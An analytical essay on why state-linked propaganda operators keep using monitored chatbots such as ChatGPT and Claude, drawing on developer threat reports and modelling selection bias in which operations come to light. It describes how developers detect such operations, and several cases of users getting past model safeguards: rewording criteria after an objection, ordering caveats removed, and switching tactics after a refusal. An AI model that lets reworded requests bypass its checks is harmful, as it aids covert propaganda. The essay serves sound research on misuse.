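# Why State-Linked Propagandists Still Use Monitored Commercial Chatbots

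## Monitored chatbots, downloadable models and the propagandist's choice

People who produce covert propaganda for governments now use commercial AI chatbots for part of their work. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of this misuse since February 2024, and they have repeatedly described users in Russia, China and Iran. Yet anyone can download a language model for free and run it on a private computer, where its developer cannot see what they type. It is not obvious why people whose work depends on secrecy still use a product whose maker can monitor them.

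OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, likely Chinese in origin, whose users had the chatbot produce comments and cartoons attacking American data centers and technology policy. OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, so the users had to reach it through VPNs, which disguise where a connection comes from. They went to this trouble to use an American model against American AI even though Chinese models were available. OpenAI noted the irony but said it was "not in a position to determine what drove this choice."

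### Who does what in an influence operation

*Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) defines an influence operation as a covert or deceptive effort to influence the opinions of a target audience. Under this definition, the message may be true, and anyone may be behind it. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines the term similarly, but includes efforts to influence political outcomes as well as opinions, and says the deceit consists of hiding who is behind the effort or what they want.

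An operation is state-linked when a government body runs it, or when a firm or individual runs it for a government or in line with one. The strength of that link varies widely, and some operations have no visible link at all. For example, OpenAI reported an operation in February 2026 that defended an alleged Russian cult leader under arrest in Argentina and was partly the work of a for-hire actor in Pakistan.

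The operator is the person or team that writes the posts and runs the fake accounts day to day. The principal is the official or agency that orders the work and pays for it. There is often a contractor between them, a private firm or freelancer that the principal pays. One of the June 2026 groups seems to have had all three, since its users likely belonged to the social media team of a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. In such an arrangement, the person who picks the chatbot may be far removed from the official who would be embarrassed if its use were discovered.

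### Five ways to get the text, and who is watching each

A hosted model runs on its developer's machines. Users reach it through a chat service or through an API, an interface that lets their own software send requests to the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. Self-hosting means running such a model on owned or rented machines. An operator therefore has roughly five ways to use a model, which differ in who can read the prompts (the instructions the user types) and who can cut off the operator's access.

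| Route | Who can read the prompts | Who can cut access |
|---|---|---|
| Chat account with a Western developer | The developer | The developer |
| The same developer's API | The developer | The developer |
| Hosted service in the operator's own country | The company that runs it, and any authority able to compel that company | The same company or authority |
| Open-weight model on a third party's servers | The hosting company | The hosting company |
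| Self-hosting | The operator's own organisation, and in principle the owner of any rented machine | Nobody, on machines the operator owns; the rental company, on rented ones |

A host that can read what users send does not necessarily do so, and hosts differ in what they keep and whether anyone looks at it. A domestic service may be the safest hosted option for an operator working for the government that supervises the service, but a poor one for an operator working against that government.

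Goldstein and colleagues explain that an API lets a developer sell access to a model, track its use and restrict who can use it, without releasing the model itself. Once someone has downloaded a model, the developer can't supervise it in this way. That person can also retrain it, for instance to stop it refusing requests, which produces what people call an uncensored model.

Using an open-weight model does not always prevent monitoring. If an operator uses one through someone else's website, whoever runs the site may be able to observe that use. Self-hosting avoids this, but social media platforms can still see the posts and the accounts that publish them. The operator's colleagues may also use a monitored chatbot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT in October 2025 to help plan a campaign against Sanae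 Takaichi, who soon afterwards became Japan's prime minister. The model refused. About two weeks later, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. According to the user, platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. Other reports from this user mentioned police teams running the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek and Qwen on local machines. OpenAI could not confirm this, and heard about it only because the user had described it to ChatGPT.

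Most published cases involve chat accounts rather than API customers. All four influence operations in OpenAI's February 2026 report used ChatGPT accounts, as did those it reported in June and August. The one API customer in the February report belonged to a romance scam, very likely in Cambodia, that had automated a flirtatious receptionist. Influence operators may mostly work by hand. Another possible explanation is that uniform automated requests give investigators less evidence than a chat history full of plans and complaints from the boss. If so, API users are harder to find and the published cases undercount them.

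### How a developer finds an operation

OpenAI (2025) says it looks at patterns of behavior rather than isolated exchanges with the model. That makes sense, because most of an operator's requests are innocuous on their own. For example, anyone might ask the model to translate a paragraph about electricity prices.

Some investigations start with a tip. OpenAI began investigating a Russian-origin account used to write articles about African politics after a lead from Meta, the owner of Facebook. The user mostly prompted in English but sometimes pasted in instructions in Russian and attributed them to a manager.

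Language and working hours help investigators work out where an account is run from, even when a VPN hides its location. In OpenAI's *Operation "Sponsored Discontent"* (2025), the accounts were active during mainland Chinese business hours. They also produced Spanish-language articles that Latin American news sites published, in some cases with a credit that led to a named Chinese company.

A developer's most telling evidence probably comes from comparing what its model wrote with what later appears in public. In a case tied to Rybar, a Russia-origin network on Telegram and X, a single prompt yielded seven tweets, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. Someone looking only at X would have had little reason to connect those accounts. Light editing does not seem to prevent a match. Someone removed the em-dashes from one operator's article before a Ghanaian website published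 it, apparently to hide that a machine wrote it. The edit garbled the sentences, but OpenAI still recognised the text.

Investigators also compare new accounts with old operations. The police-linked user described a website labelled "pro-Japan exhibition hall". OpenAI recognized that phrase as the logo of a site it had linked in May 2024 to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese operation.

None of this reliably shows who an operation is working for. Users in one of the June 2026 groups wrote like people connected to China's public security system, but OpenAI could not establish which institution they worked for. According to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*, OpenAI also did not name who ultimately ran the Russian and Iranian campaigns it reported in October 2026.

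### What happens after a find

When OpenAI finds malicious use, it bans the accounts, shares what it has learned with partners where it thinks that appropriate, and publishes a threat report (Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues, 2025, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*). By the report's count, there were over 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, including scams and hacking as well as propaganda. For an operator, exposure means being discovered by the developer and facing whichever of these steps follow.

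A refusal is much milder than a ban. In the Takaichi episode, the user could still log in after the refusal and ask for help with the paperwork. Even a ban does not necessarily end an operation. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) concerns a Russian-origin operation, apparently the work of a marketing company, that OpenAI had already exposed a year earlier.

OpenAI usually grades the influence operations it reports on the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo (2020), in *The Breakout Scale*, proposed before co-writing OpenAI's threat reports. It has six categories:

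1. The content stays within one community on one platform.
2. It reaches new communities on a single platform, or sits on several platforms without catching on anywhere.
3. It catches on across several platforms.
4. Mainstream media pick it up.
5. Celebrities, politicians or other prominent people repeat it.
6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it carries a call for violence.

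The June 2026 campaigns rated a One. The Russian campaign of October 2026 was the first Five that OpenAI had reported.

Nimmo designed the scale to measure spread rather than persuasion because outsiders seldom know what an operation was trying to achieve and cannot measure shifts in opinion while it is still running. A low grade is therefore decent evidence that few people saw the material, but a high grade does not show that it changed anyone's mind. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* adds that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but is a poor fit for those that do not.

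### What researchers expected in 2023

The 2023 paper by Goldstein and colleagues is the best record of what informed people expected before the threat reports began. It grew out of an October 2021 workshop of 30 specialists and a collaboration between OpenAI, Stanford's Internet Observatory and a Georgetown University research center. The researchers expected language models to make propaganda cheaper, which would lead more actors to use it, and they thought propaganda-for-hire firms would become more important.

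They backed the point about cost with a short calculation. Suppose a propagandist earns a wage *w* per hour and can write *h* posts in that time. Each post then costs *w/h*. If a model drafts the posts instead, someone still has to check them. Let a reviewer get through *r* drafts an hour, let each draft cost *c* to generate, and let a fraction *p* of drafts be usable. A usable post now costs (*c + w/r*)/*p*. For a downloaded model, or one whose training cost is spread over many campaigns, *c* shrinks towards the price of electricity, and the machine wins whenever

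*r/h* > 1/*p*.

If one draft in five is usable, reviewing drafts is faster than writing posts as long as a reviewer can read more than five drafts in the time it takes to write one post, which is easy to do.

The calculation compares models with people, so it is less useful for choosing between models. A better model would raise *p* and save reviewing time, which favors whichever model writes best. But an operator choosing between a hosted model and a private one also has to weigh the chance that the model's owner is monitoring its use. The calculation has no term for that risk, and the paper doesn't estimate it.

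Goldstein and colleagues saw reasons for propagandists to use either downloadable or monitored models. In 2022 the most capable models were private or available only through APIs that their developers could monitor, while moderately capable ones were free to download. They thought any nation-state and many firms could probably adapt a downloadable model to a particular task, which suggested that governments would run their own models early. But they also expected ease of use to drive uptake, as it had with fake faces. A few years earlier, a propagandist who wanted a realistic fake face had to run the image model personally. Then a website began giving such faces to anyone with a browser, and they became common in influence operations. Goldstein and colleagues also doubted that access rules would keep propagandists away from restricted models, because governments were outsourcing to marketing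 firms that had legitimate reasons to be customers. They presented these possibilities as plausible futures, not as a forecast.

The paper predicted that fresh wording for every post would make propaganda harder to discover, since platforms used to catch campaigns by spotting identical text across many accounts. That may well be right for platforms, but the prediction depends heavily on whether the operator uses a hosted or a downloadable model. The developer of a hosted model can match each new wording to the account that asked for it.

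They also feared that models would spare propagandists some dangerous shortcuts. Russian operators had once hired real freelance journalists to write for fake outlets, and the freelancers exposed the operation when they looked into their employers. A model that writes long articles removes the need for such people. But in the October 2026 campaign, CNA reports, the Russian operators still hired unwitting locals in Latin America to staff a fake think tank. OpenAI found references to the think tank in internal reports that the operators had written with ChatGPT.

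### The competing explanations

The most useful facts for explaining why operators stay on monitored services would be how much exposure harms them and how many have already moved to self-hosted open-weight models. The proposed explanations are compatible with one another, and different ones may hold for different operators.

Propagandists' apparent preference for monitored chatbots may partly reflect the fact that a developer can only catch people who use its product, so those who have left drop out of its reports. Commercial models may also do the work better, especially in languages the operator writes badly. A chat account is cheap and quick to open, whereas self-hosting takes hardware and someone who can run it. Or the decision may fall to contractors and junior staff who want to save themselves effort and will not bear the consequences. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations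 at Clemson University, gives a similar explanation of the October case in WXXI News' *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). He says Russian "underlings" took the same shortcut many office workers take, "but in this case it helped get them caught."

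## What the developers' reports recorded

In 2023, most public knowledge of covert propaganda came from social media companies and outside researchers, who saw only finished posts. That August, according to OpenAI, Meta attributed Spamouflage to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement. But a post rarely shows whether a language model helped write it, let alone which one. The models' developers hold the prompts, so the public had little evidence of how propagandists used the models until the developers began publishing their findings.

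### How the record built up

OpenAI's first report, a joint effort with Microsoft in February 2024, dealt with hackers. It covered Iranian, Chinese, North Korean and Russian groups, according to SC Media's *Google reveals Gemini AI use by more than 40 state-sponsored APTs*. Its findings were consistent with Google's later conclusion that such groups had become more productive without gaining new abilities.

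In May 2024, OpenAI published a report devoted to influence operations. According to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops*, the report described five operations and rated none of them above a Two on the Breakout Scale. The Decoder described three of them. A previously unknown Russian network, nicknamed "Bad Grammar", used OpenAI's models to write political comments for Telegram. Spamouflage produced content that praised China and attacked its critics. An Iranian group called the International Union of Virtual Media wrote articles against Israel and the United States. Some campaigns also generated replies to their own posts to make them look popular, but few real people joined in.

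None of the five relied on AI alone. Nimmo told NPR, in a story carried by Michigan Public (2024), that the operators were mixing human and machine writing. He thought the models helped with volume and translation but not with the main difficulty, which was reaching people credibly. OpenAI's *Influence and cyber operations* (October 2024) recorded more varied requests. Some users just wanted text, while others had the model analyze social media posts and then draft replies.

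Google followed on January 29, 2025, with *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI*, a report on its Gemini chatbot that treats influence operators linked to Iran, China and Russia separately from hackers. Google counted as influence operators those who try to sway online audiences in a deceptive, coordinated way, for instance with fake accounts. A Google spokesperson told TechTarget that the research ran throughout 2024. Iran-linked operators accounted for three quarters of the use Google found among influence operators, according to *America's Adversaries Use AI for Malign Influence, But Not to Great Effect* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington think tank. Google concluded that AI was "not yet the game-changer it is sometimes portrayed to be."

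The Iranian share reflects only operators who used Gemini and were noticed, and Russian or Chinese operators may have preferred other services. OpenAI's reports suggest a different set of heavy users. In June 2025, for example, Nimmo and colleagues judged that four of their ten cases, which included hacking and social engineering, likely came from China.

Google has continued its series, though much of it concerns hacking. Google (2025) updated the study that November, focusing on malware that uses AI while it runs. In a February 2026 report, Google said it had not yet seen influence operators achieve any breakthrough capability. The report, as quoted by Tom's Hardware, described people in China, Iran, Russia and Saudi Arabia using Gemini to produce political satire and propaganda, some of it for printed posters. Google had not found any of this material in circulation. It published a further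 update, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), in May.

Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first threat report in March 2025. It described a commercial network that ran more than 100 invented personas for clients. According to Candid.Technology, Claude wrote the content and decided when each account should comment, like or share. The work resembled a state campaign, but nobody established a link to a state. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), published in August 2025, was mostly about cybercrime. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that September, is the company's most important report for this question. It covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and it contains nine influence cases.

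OpenAI published four reports on influence operations, in February, June, August and October 2026. The October report described a Russian operation that OpenAI named "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one it named "Bogus Bylines". Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations* gives their grades.

The developers' running totals do not count influence operations separately. OpenAI's total of over 40 networks covers every kind of misuse, and Google's January 2025 figure of more than 40 counts state-sponsored hacking groups from at least 20 countries. Adding up individual reports gives a partial count of 23 influence operations: five that OpenAI described in May 2024, nine in its four reports of 2026, and nine from Anthropic. This count leaves out everything OpenAI published between its May 2024 and 2026 reports.

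Not all 23 were state-linked. Anthropic tied four of its nine cases to a state. The other five came from a French advertising agency, a Turkish technology company with a platform for manipulating Malaysian elections, a lone operator in Bangladesh, media staff of an exiled Iranian opposition group, and a Kenyan marketer. Anthropic also says it picked cases that were notable and novel, so the proportions can't be used to estimate how common state use is.

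### Fifteen state-linked cases

The cases below all have some link to a state, but the strength of the link varies a lot. The strongest link is to a named ministry, and the weakest is a likely country of origin plus a message that suits its government. A dash means the source mentions no other model.

| Reported | Case | Origin and actor | Main use of the model | Other models | Breakout category |
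|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024, The Decoder | Spamouflage | China; people associated with law enforcement, according to Meta | Content praising China and attacking its critics | – | 2 or lower |
| May 2024, The Decoder | International Union of Virtual Media | Iran; self-styled media union | Articles | – | 2 or lower |
| Oct 2024 and Oct 2025, OpenAI | "Stop News" | Russia; apparently a marketing company | Prompts for videos (2025) | Unnamed models | 3 (2024 rating) |
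| Feb 2026, OpenAI | "No Bell" | Likely Russia; one account, with a manager | Long articles and posts on African politics | Gemini | Low 4 |
| Feb 2026, OpenAI | "Fish Food" | Likely Russia; accounts linked to Rybar | Batches of comments, translation | – | High 3 |
| Feb 2026, OpenAI | "Cyber special operations" | China; individual linked to law enforcement | Editing status reports | DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, according to the user | Not graded |
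| June 2026, OpenAI | "Data Center Bandwagon" | Likely China; private firm with provincial government clients | Comments and images | – | No breakout seen |
| June 2026, OpenAI | "Tech and Tariffs" | Likely China; institution unknown | Comments and cartoons | – | 1 |
| Aug 2026, OpenAI | Burke Institute | Very likely Russia; employer unknown | Posts promoting a supposed think tank | – | Low 3 |
| Sept 2026, Anthropic | Radio Lengo Songo | Russia; local coordinator for a Wagner influence unit | Radio scripts, posts, staff contracts | – | 4 |
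| Sept 2026, Anthropic | Russian state media | Russia; staff and contractors | Articles, captions, voiceover scripts | – | Not graded |
| Sept 2026, Anthropic | Iranian propaganda bodies | Iran; three named institutions | Plans, manuals, multilingual content | – | 3 |
| Sept 2026, Anthropic | Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | United Arab Emirates; one actor tied to government officials | Briefings, profiles, ghostwritten testimony | – | 3 |
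| Oct 2026, Qazinform | "Dark Clark" | Russia; employer unknown | Internal reports | – | 5 |
| Oct 2026, Qazinform | "Bogus Bylines" | Iran; apparently a firm for hire | Articles and pitches to editors | – | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |

Other developers' models appear in only three of the fifteen cases. The true number is probably higher, since OpenAI and Anthropic usually learn of such use only when a user mentions it. Nimmo and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that they were increasingly finding people who used several models at once.

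The grades have little to do with how much AI an operation used. All four cases that reached a Four or a Five got their stories into real news outlets. The public radio station KIOS reports that OpenAI saw the same pattern in its October cases, where campaigns that placed stories in established media seemed to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

### What the operators asked for

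Short comments are the most familiar request. The users in "Tech and Tariffs" asked for them in bulk, in a colloquial tone and under a character limit. The people promoting the Burke Institute had ChatGPT write replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack. These replies usually ended with a request to follow the institute's channel.

Much of the work involves more than one language. The "Fish Food" users prompted in Russian and received text in Russian, English and Spanish. Anthropic's Iranian users worked in six languages and planned for 20. Operators also ask for edits that hide a text's origin. The Burke Institute's promoters told ChatGPT to remove any linguistic trace of Russian, and several other operators wanted prose that did not sound machine-written.

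Images and code are less common. One Burke Institute operator had ChatGPT design logos for a dozen Telegram channels. The "Data Center Bandwagon" users asked for code to automate logins across several social media platforms and for help with chores such as extracting usernames from a list and formatting worksheets.

In at least eight of the fifteen cases, users asked the model to write or polish the operation's internal documents, including progress reports, plans and staff contracts. These requests are harder to understand than the others, because the target audience never reads such documents, so improving them doesn't improve the propaganda, and the developer may well learn from them who is being targeted and how. Yet internal documents were the main use in "Dark Clark", and material meant for the public was a minority of the workload.

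Progress reports are also hard to use as evidence, because people write them to impress their superiors. The "Dark Clark" operators took credit for events they had nothing to do with. A developer that reads such a report can be certain only that someone wrote it. It has to check the report's claims against outside evidence, which OpenAI could only partly do.

### "Tech and Tariffs"

The users in this case had obvious reasons to avoid an American chatbot. They were producing propaganda for the Chinese side of a technology dispute with the United States, and some of their other tasks sounded like police work. OpenAI found them asking for assessments of the risks to public opinion from protests, school bullying, petitions to the authorities and crowd movements in Shanghai. One user called its accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform with criticism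 or trolling, and told ChatGPT to produce content that would benefit China.

Most of the output was short English comments and cartoons, which accounts that were likely fake then posted on X. The usual theme was that the United States wanted to dominate technology and set its rules, with tariffs, rare earths, AI and 5G as examples. The users asked for cartoons that showed President Trump but not China or its leader, Xi Jinping. They also requested large batches of comments in Chinese, some attacking Israel or repeating anti-Jewish tropes and others harassing Chinese dissidents. For audiences elsewhere, they requested text in Italian, Japanese and the traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan.

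Users of the same accounts had ChatGPT edit work reports and asked it to design a system for monitoring public opinion that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", download videos for analysis and send alerts. ChatGPT replied with about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data, but none on collecting it.

OpenAI also linked the group to a campaign against the company itself. From late 2025, a set of likely fake accounts on X falsely claimed that their ChatGPT data had been compromised and that their lives had suffered as a result. OpenAI's models had not written these claims. The link is based on the accounts' behavior. They repeatedly interacted with the accounts posting the "Tech and Tariffs" material and reposted a text that one of the banned users had generated. Accounts from both sets also once quoted the same post by an unrelated person within a few hours of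 each other. OpenAI says only that the two sets were likely part of one network, which seems appropriate for this kind of evidence.

If they were, one part of the network was warning the public that ChatGPT exposed its users' data while another part was giving ChatGPT its work reports. The people involved probably either did not believe their own warning or did not connect it with their own use of ChatGPT. The two parts may also never have spoken to each other.

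Most of the campaign's posts drew little or no visible engagement, but OpenAI still considered the campaign significant. It compared the campaign to Chinese-origin operations that had attacked Western rare-earth companies in 2022, and pointed out that the Chinese Communist Party had recently made AI a strategic priority. OpenAI was itself a target and was reporting on threats to American AI, so it had some interest in finding the attack important. The comparison is plausible, but much less certain than the account of what the users typed.

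### State institutions on Claude

OpenAI could not say whom the "Tech and Tariffs" users worked for. Anthropic's September 2026 cases are more useful here because several of them lead to a named institution. The people in these cases used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude. Anthropic found no influence operator using its more capable Fable and Mythos models.

Four of the accounts belonged to people who supplied Russian state media with material. One user was a former editor-in-chief of Sputnik Moldova, the Moldovan branch of a Russian state outlet, who had Claude turn Romanian and Moldovan news, polls and opposition posts into Russian-language articles. These ran on Sputnik Moldova's Telegram channel and on the state news agency RIA Novosti. Other outlets then repeated the stories, which made them seem independently confirmed. The user also spread fabricated claims about Moldova's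 president, Maia Sandu, before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025.

Another user was a contractor with links to Russia who wrote for Latin America. The contractor took material from Telegram and had Claude rework it in Latin American Spanish, both for Sputnik's Spanish service and for a Telegram channel that posed as independent. A Sputnik presenter and producer supervised the work. A third person, employed by a state-owned outlet, used Claude for television news tickers, captions, headlines and voiceover scripts, based partly on material from Russia's foreign intelligence service and defense ministry. At least one of these texts aired. Anthropic also found that a post on Sputnik Africa's X account exactly matched a text by Claude.

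In one of the Russian state media cases, Claude marked some claims as unverified. The user told it to drop the caveats and present everything as confirmed.

These four accounts are a borderline case of an influence operation. Sputnik and RIA Novosti are openly Russian, and using a chatbot to write their captions does not hide who is speaking. Anthropic's definition still includes them, because it covers attempts to distort public debate that "typically", but not always, hide their origin. The supposedly independent Telegram channel and the staged confirmations better fit a narrower definition that requires a hidden origin. Anthropic could not tell how much of the outlets' total output passed through Claude, and its matches ranged from broadcast copy to a Telegram post with about 2,000 views.

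The Iranian cases involve three accounts, each run from within a state propaganda body or on its behalf. People in Iran cannot access Claude directly, so the users connected through VPNs and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly told Claude their locations, institutions and roles, and some of their documents had the institution's name in the footer.

One user worked for the Islamic Culture and Communications Organization, which belongs to Iran's culture ministry and has attachés abroad. This user had Claude produce official planning documents, including a nine-part program for international influence and complete organizational plans for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Another user worked for the Islamic Propaganda Office of Khorasan Razavi province, which ran what it called a cognitive warfare command room from a seminary in Mashhad. There, dozens of activists repackaged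 the security services' public statements under invented personas and paid to spread them through more than 100 channels on Iranian platforms. Anthropic traced the third account to a director-level official at the Bina Cultural Observatory, who wrote messages in the voice of a spokesman for the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's ideological military force, and attributed false claims about the 2026 war to American research institutes such as RAND.

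Anthropic rated the Iranian activity a Three because it had seen the content on several platforms. The examples it found on the Iranian messaging service Eitaa were aimed at Persian speakers in Iran. Claude seems to have helped mainly with bureaucratic work. Anthropic judged that writing the manuals, target databases and campaign plans would otherwise have taken a fully staffed office.

The case from the United Arab Emirates involved a single user, whom Anthropic linked with high confidence to government officials. The user's aim, according to a file given to Claude in hundreds of sessions, was to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, worldwide. The file listed senior Emirati officials as the intended readers of the work. The user built a network of about 300 fake influencer accounts and a front organization that copied the identity of a real Swiss one. Claude also helped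 profile 18 members of the European Parliament and compile files on United Nations experts who had criticized the Emirates' conduct in Sudan.

The most ambitious part was testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, written so that neither speech mentioned the Emirates. Anthropic is inconsistent about whether this succeeded. It refers to testimony delivered in a live session in its summary of trends, but says in the case study that it cannot confirm any testimony reached its intended audience. Anthropic rated the operation a Three.

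Claude played a persona called "Deadshot" on this user's own private platform. Someone who can set up such a platform could probably also have connected it to an open-weight model, given suitable hardware, so a lack of technical skill alone is unlikely to explain why they used Claude.

In another Russian case, a Russian speaker in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, used Claude to supply material to Radio Lengo Songo and help manage its staff. Russia's Wagner mercenary group had founded and funded the station. Anthropic linked the user to a Wagner influence unit that Russia's foreign intelligence service is thought to have taken over. Claude drafted employment contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, and it scored the staff's articles to help decide whom to fire. When Claude objected that the scoring had a political slant, the user relabeled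 the criteria in neutral terms and continued. Claude refused a request to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, and the user switched to claims from anonymous sources instead.

Together these cases show that distant freelancers are not the only people using monitored models, but they do not show that the institutions approved. An official may have drafted a ministerial plan with Claude and submitted it without telling anyone that Claude was involved. The best evidence of approval comes from Anthropic's reporting on surveillance, outside its influence cases. A local state security bureau in China used Claude for daily briefings on dissidents abroad, and made this office procedure by writing up the method as a manual for its staff. The manual included a prompt telling Claude to act as an intelligence analyst in the service of the state.

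### What the reports say about motive

The developers know a great deal about what these users typed but very little about why they chose ChatGPT or Claude. In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that it could not determine why Chinese operators had chosen American AI. It also cited its February findings that China's "cyber special operations" emphasize Chinese open-weight models on local machines. This makes the choice more puzzling, since at least some people doing similar work for the Chinese state apparently had an alternative that OpenAI could not monitor.

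Anthropic comes closer to an explanation when it describes what its users gained. Claude let one employee of a Russian outlet produce far more than they could have alone, and it gave the Iranian institutions paperwork that would have needed a whole office. OpenAI, according to Qazinform, also said that AI had made its October operators more efficient and more fluent. But both companies compare working with a model to working without one. An operator who downloaded Qwen or DeepSeek would have had some of the same gains, and neither company estimates how much smaller those gains would have been.

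The developers quote no prompt in which a user explains the choice of model, either in "Tech and Tariffs" or in Anthropic's state-linked cases. This is unsurprising, as people seldom tell a chatbot why they are using it. Linvill's remark about Russian underlings taking a shortcut is an outsider's informed guess. Until an operator gives an interview or someone leaks a procurement file, researchers can only infer the reasons from circumstances such as the tasks, the employer and what the operator did after a ban.

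## The view that we see only the operators who get caught

OpenAI and Anthropic catch only operators who use their own services, and that would still be true if 99 in 100 propagandists had moved to private machines years ago. On this view there is little to explain, because some operators stayed on monitored chatbots and got caught, and nobody hears about the rest.

Darren Linvill raised a doubt of this kind in June 2026, after OpenAI banned the likely Chinese accounts that had criticized American data centers. If China were serious about using chatbots to influence the debate over data centers, he told Al Jazeera, "I question if they would use OpenAI to do it," according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. The obvious alternative is a model that no American company can monitor, though the article does not quote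 him on what a serious effort would use.

Analysts in the Financial Times' *How Iran's military harnesses ChatGPT* similarly thought Iran was almost certainly using AI in ways that outsiders could hardly hope to see. The newspaper reported that Iran had built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and locally designed models, running on closed networks. One anonymous cybersecurity analyst called the visible use "only the tip of the iceberg." That is one person's impression, with no estimate of how much use is hidden, and the article is mostly about hacking and military technology. Still, a state that runs private models for its hackers could presumably let its propagandists use them too.

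The best evidence for this view is the "cyber special operations" case, in which Chinese police teams seem to have relied mainly on local open-weight models. In status reports, the ChatGPT user claimed that 300 operators in one province worked on influence operations and mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere. In one update, the user counted over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms. These figures may be inflated, but even a tenth of that staff would be a large operation, and OpenAI learned of it from a single account. If that one user had not wanted help with planning and writing, OpenAI would probably have missed the campaign against Takaichi.

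### How far selection can distort the picture

Take all the state-linked influence operations that use language models, and let *h* be the share that use hosted ones. Let *d* be the probability that the public learns of a hosted operation and of the model behind it. Let *e* be the same probability for an operation that uses only self-hosted models. Among the operations the public knows about, the hosted share is then

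*hd* / (*hd* + (1 − *h*)*e*).

Suppose 30% of operations use hosted models (*h* = 0.3), and half of those come to light (*d* = 0.5), compared with 2% of the others (*e* = 0.02). The formula gives 0.15/(0.15 + 0.014), so about 91% of the known operations would use hosted models even though 70% of all operators had left monitored services.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured any of them. To see how much depends on them, it helps to rewrite the formula in terms of odds. If *s* is the hosted share in the public record, then

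*s*/(1 − *s*) = *h*/(1 − *h*) × *d*/*e*.

Only the ratio of *d* to *e* matters. In the example it is 25, and it would still be 25 if both kinds of operation were ten times harder to find. The table shows the hosted share the public would see for different true shares and ratios.

| True hosted share | *d*/*e* = 1 | *d*/*e* = 5 | *d*/*e* = 25 | *d*/*e* = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 21% | 57% | 84% |
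| 10% | 10% | 36% | 74% | 92% |
| 30% | 30% | 68% | 91% | 98% |
| 50% | 50% | 83% | 96% | 99% |
| 90% | 90% | 98% | over 99% | over 99% |

Whenever hosted operations are easier to find, the record overstates their share, but the true share depends on how much easier they are to find. A record that is 91% hosted would fit a true share of 67% if hosted operations were 5 times as likely to be found as others, and 9% if they were 100 times as likely. The arithmetic therefore weakens the claim that most operators have stayed on monitored services, but it doesn't support the claim that most have left.

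For the developers' own reports, *e* is practically zero, except when a user happens to mention a private model, as the Chinese one did. With *e* at zero, the formula gives 100% for any true share above zero. The fifteen state-linked cases in the previous section are therefore almost no evidence of how many operators use hosted models, and fifty more from the same companies would not help.

The ratio is probably high even when other investigators join in. A developer that finds an operation among its users already knows which model they used. For a self-hosted operation, someone has to find the posts and then work out which model wrote them. If outsiders find a fifth of such operations and identify the model in a tenth of those, *e* is 2%. Developers can also find operations earlier. Social media companies have to wait until posts circulate, but Anthropic, quoted by WDBO, says it may see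 an operation "while the operation is still being built."

Some operators also try to hide from social media platforms. According to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users behind the data-center campaign uploaded a report to ChatGPT that covered, in part, how to set up social media accounts that would evade the platforms' detection. Such precautions make an operation harder for outsiders to find but don't hide it from OpenAI.

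The data-center campaign also gives a rough idea of how much outsiders miss. On the day OpenAI published its findings, an NPR story looked at claims that China was behind American opposition to data centers. "We haven't found much," Linvill said of his own team's search, in Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026). *China Didn't Make People Hate Data Centers* reports that Graphika, a company that studies online influence campaigns, had not seen an organized foreign campaign either, with two exceptions: a network of accounts with AI-generated avatars that occasionally mentioned American technology companies, and a set of Facebook pages, often with administrators in Bangladesh, that may exist only to make money. Neither obviously matches the accounts OpenAI had banned.

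This doesn't reflect badly on the researchers, because the campaign was tiny and hardly anyone engaged with it. Outsiders are presumably more likely to find an operation the more people it reaches, so small campaigns should go unnoticed much more often than large ones. There could plausibly be many undetected self-hosted operations, but most of them would probably be about as obscure as this one. A self-hosted campaign that reached millions of people would be hard to miss, although investigators might never learn which model it used.

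### What the developers choose to publish

The public sees only some of the operations that developers find. Anthropic tied four of the nine influence operations in its September 2026 report to a state, but it says the report's cases "aren't typical misuse" and does not say how many it left out. If, to use a made-up rate, it published every state-linked operation it found but only one in ten of the others, then it found 54 operations, of which 7% were state-linked, compared with 44% in the report.

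An operator that journalists or another AI company already know about is also more likely to end up in a threat report than a competent newcomer that neither is looking for. Anthropic found seven of the nine cases through its own detection or investigations. It found the Wagner-linked radio case after a tip from INPACT/All Eyes on Wagner, which investigates that network, and the Kenyan case after OpenAI reported that people it had previously banned were active again.

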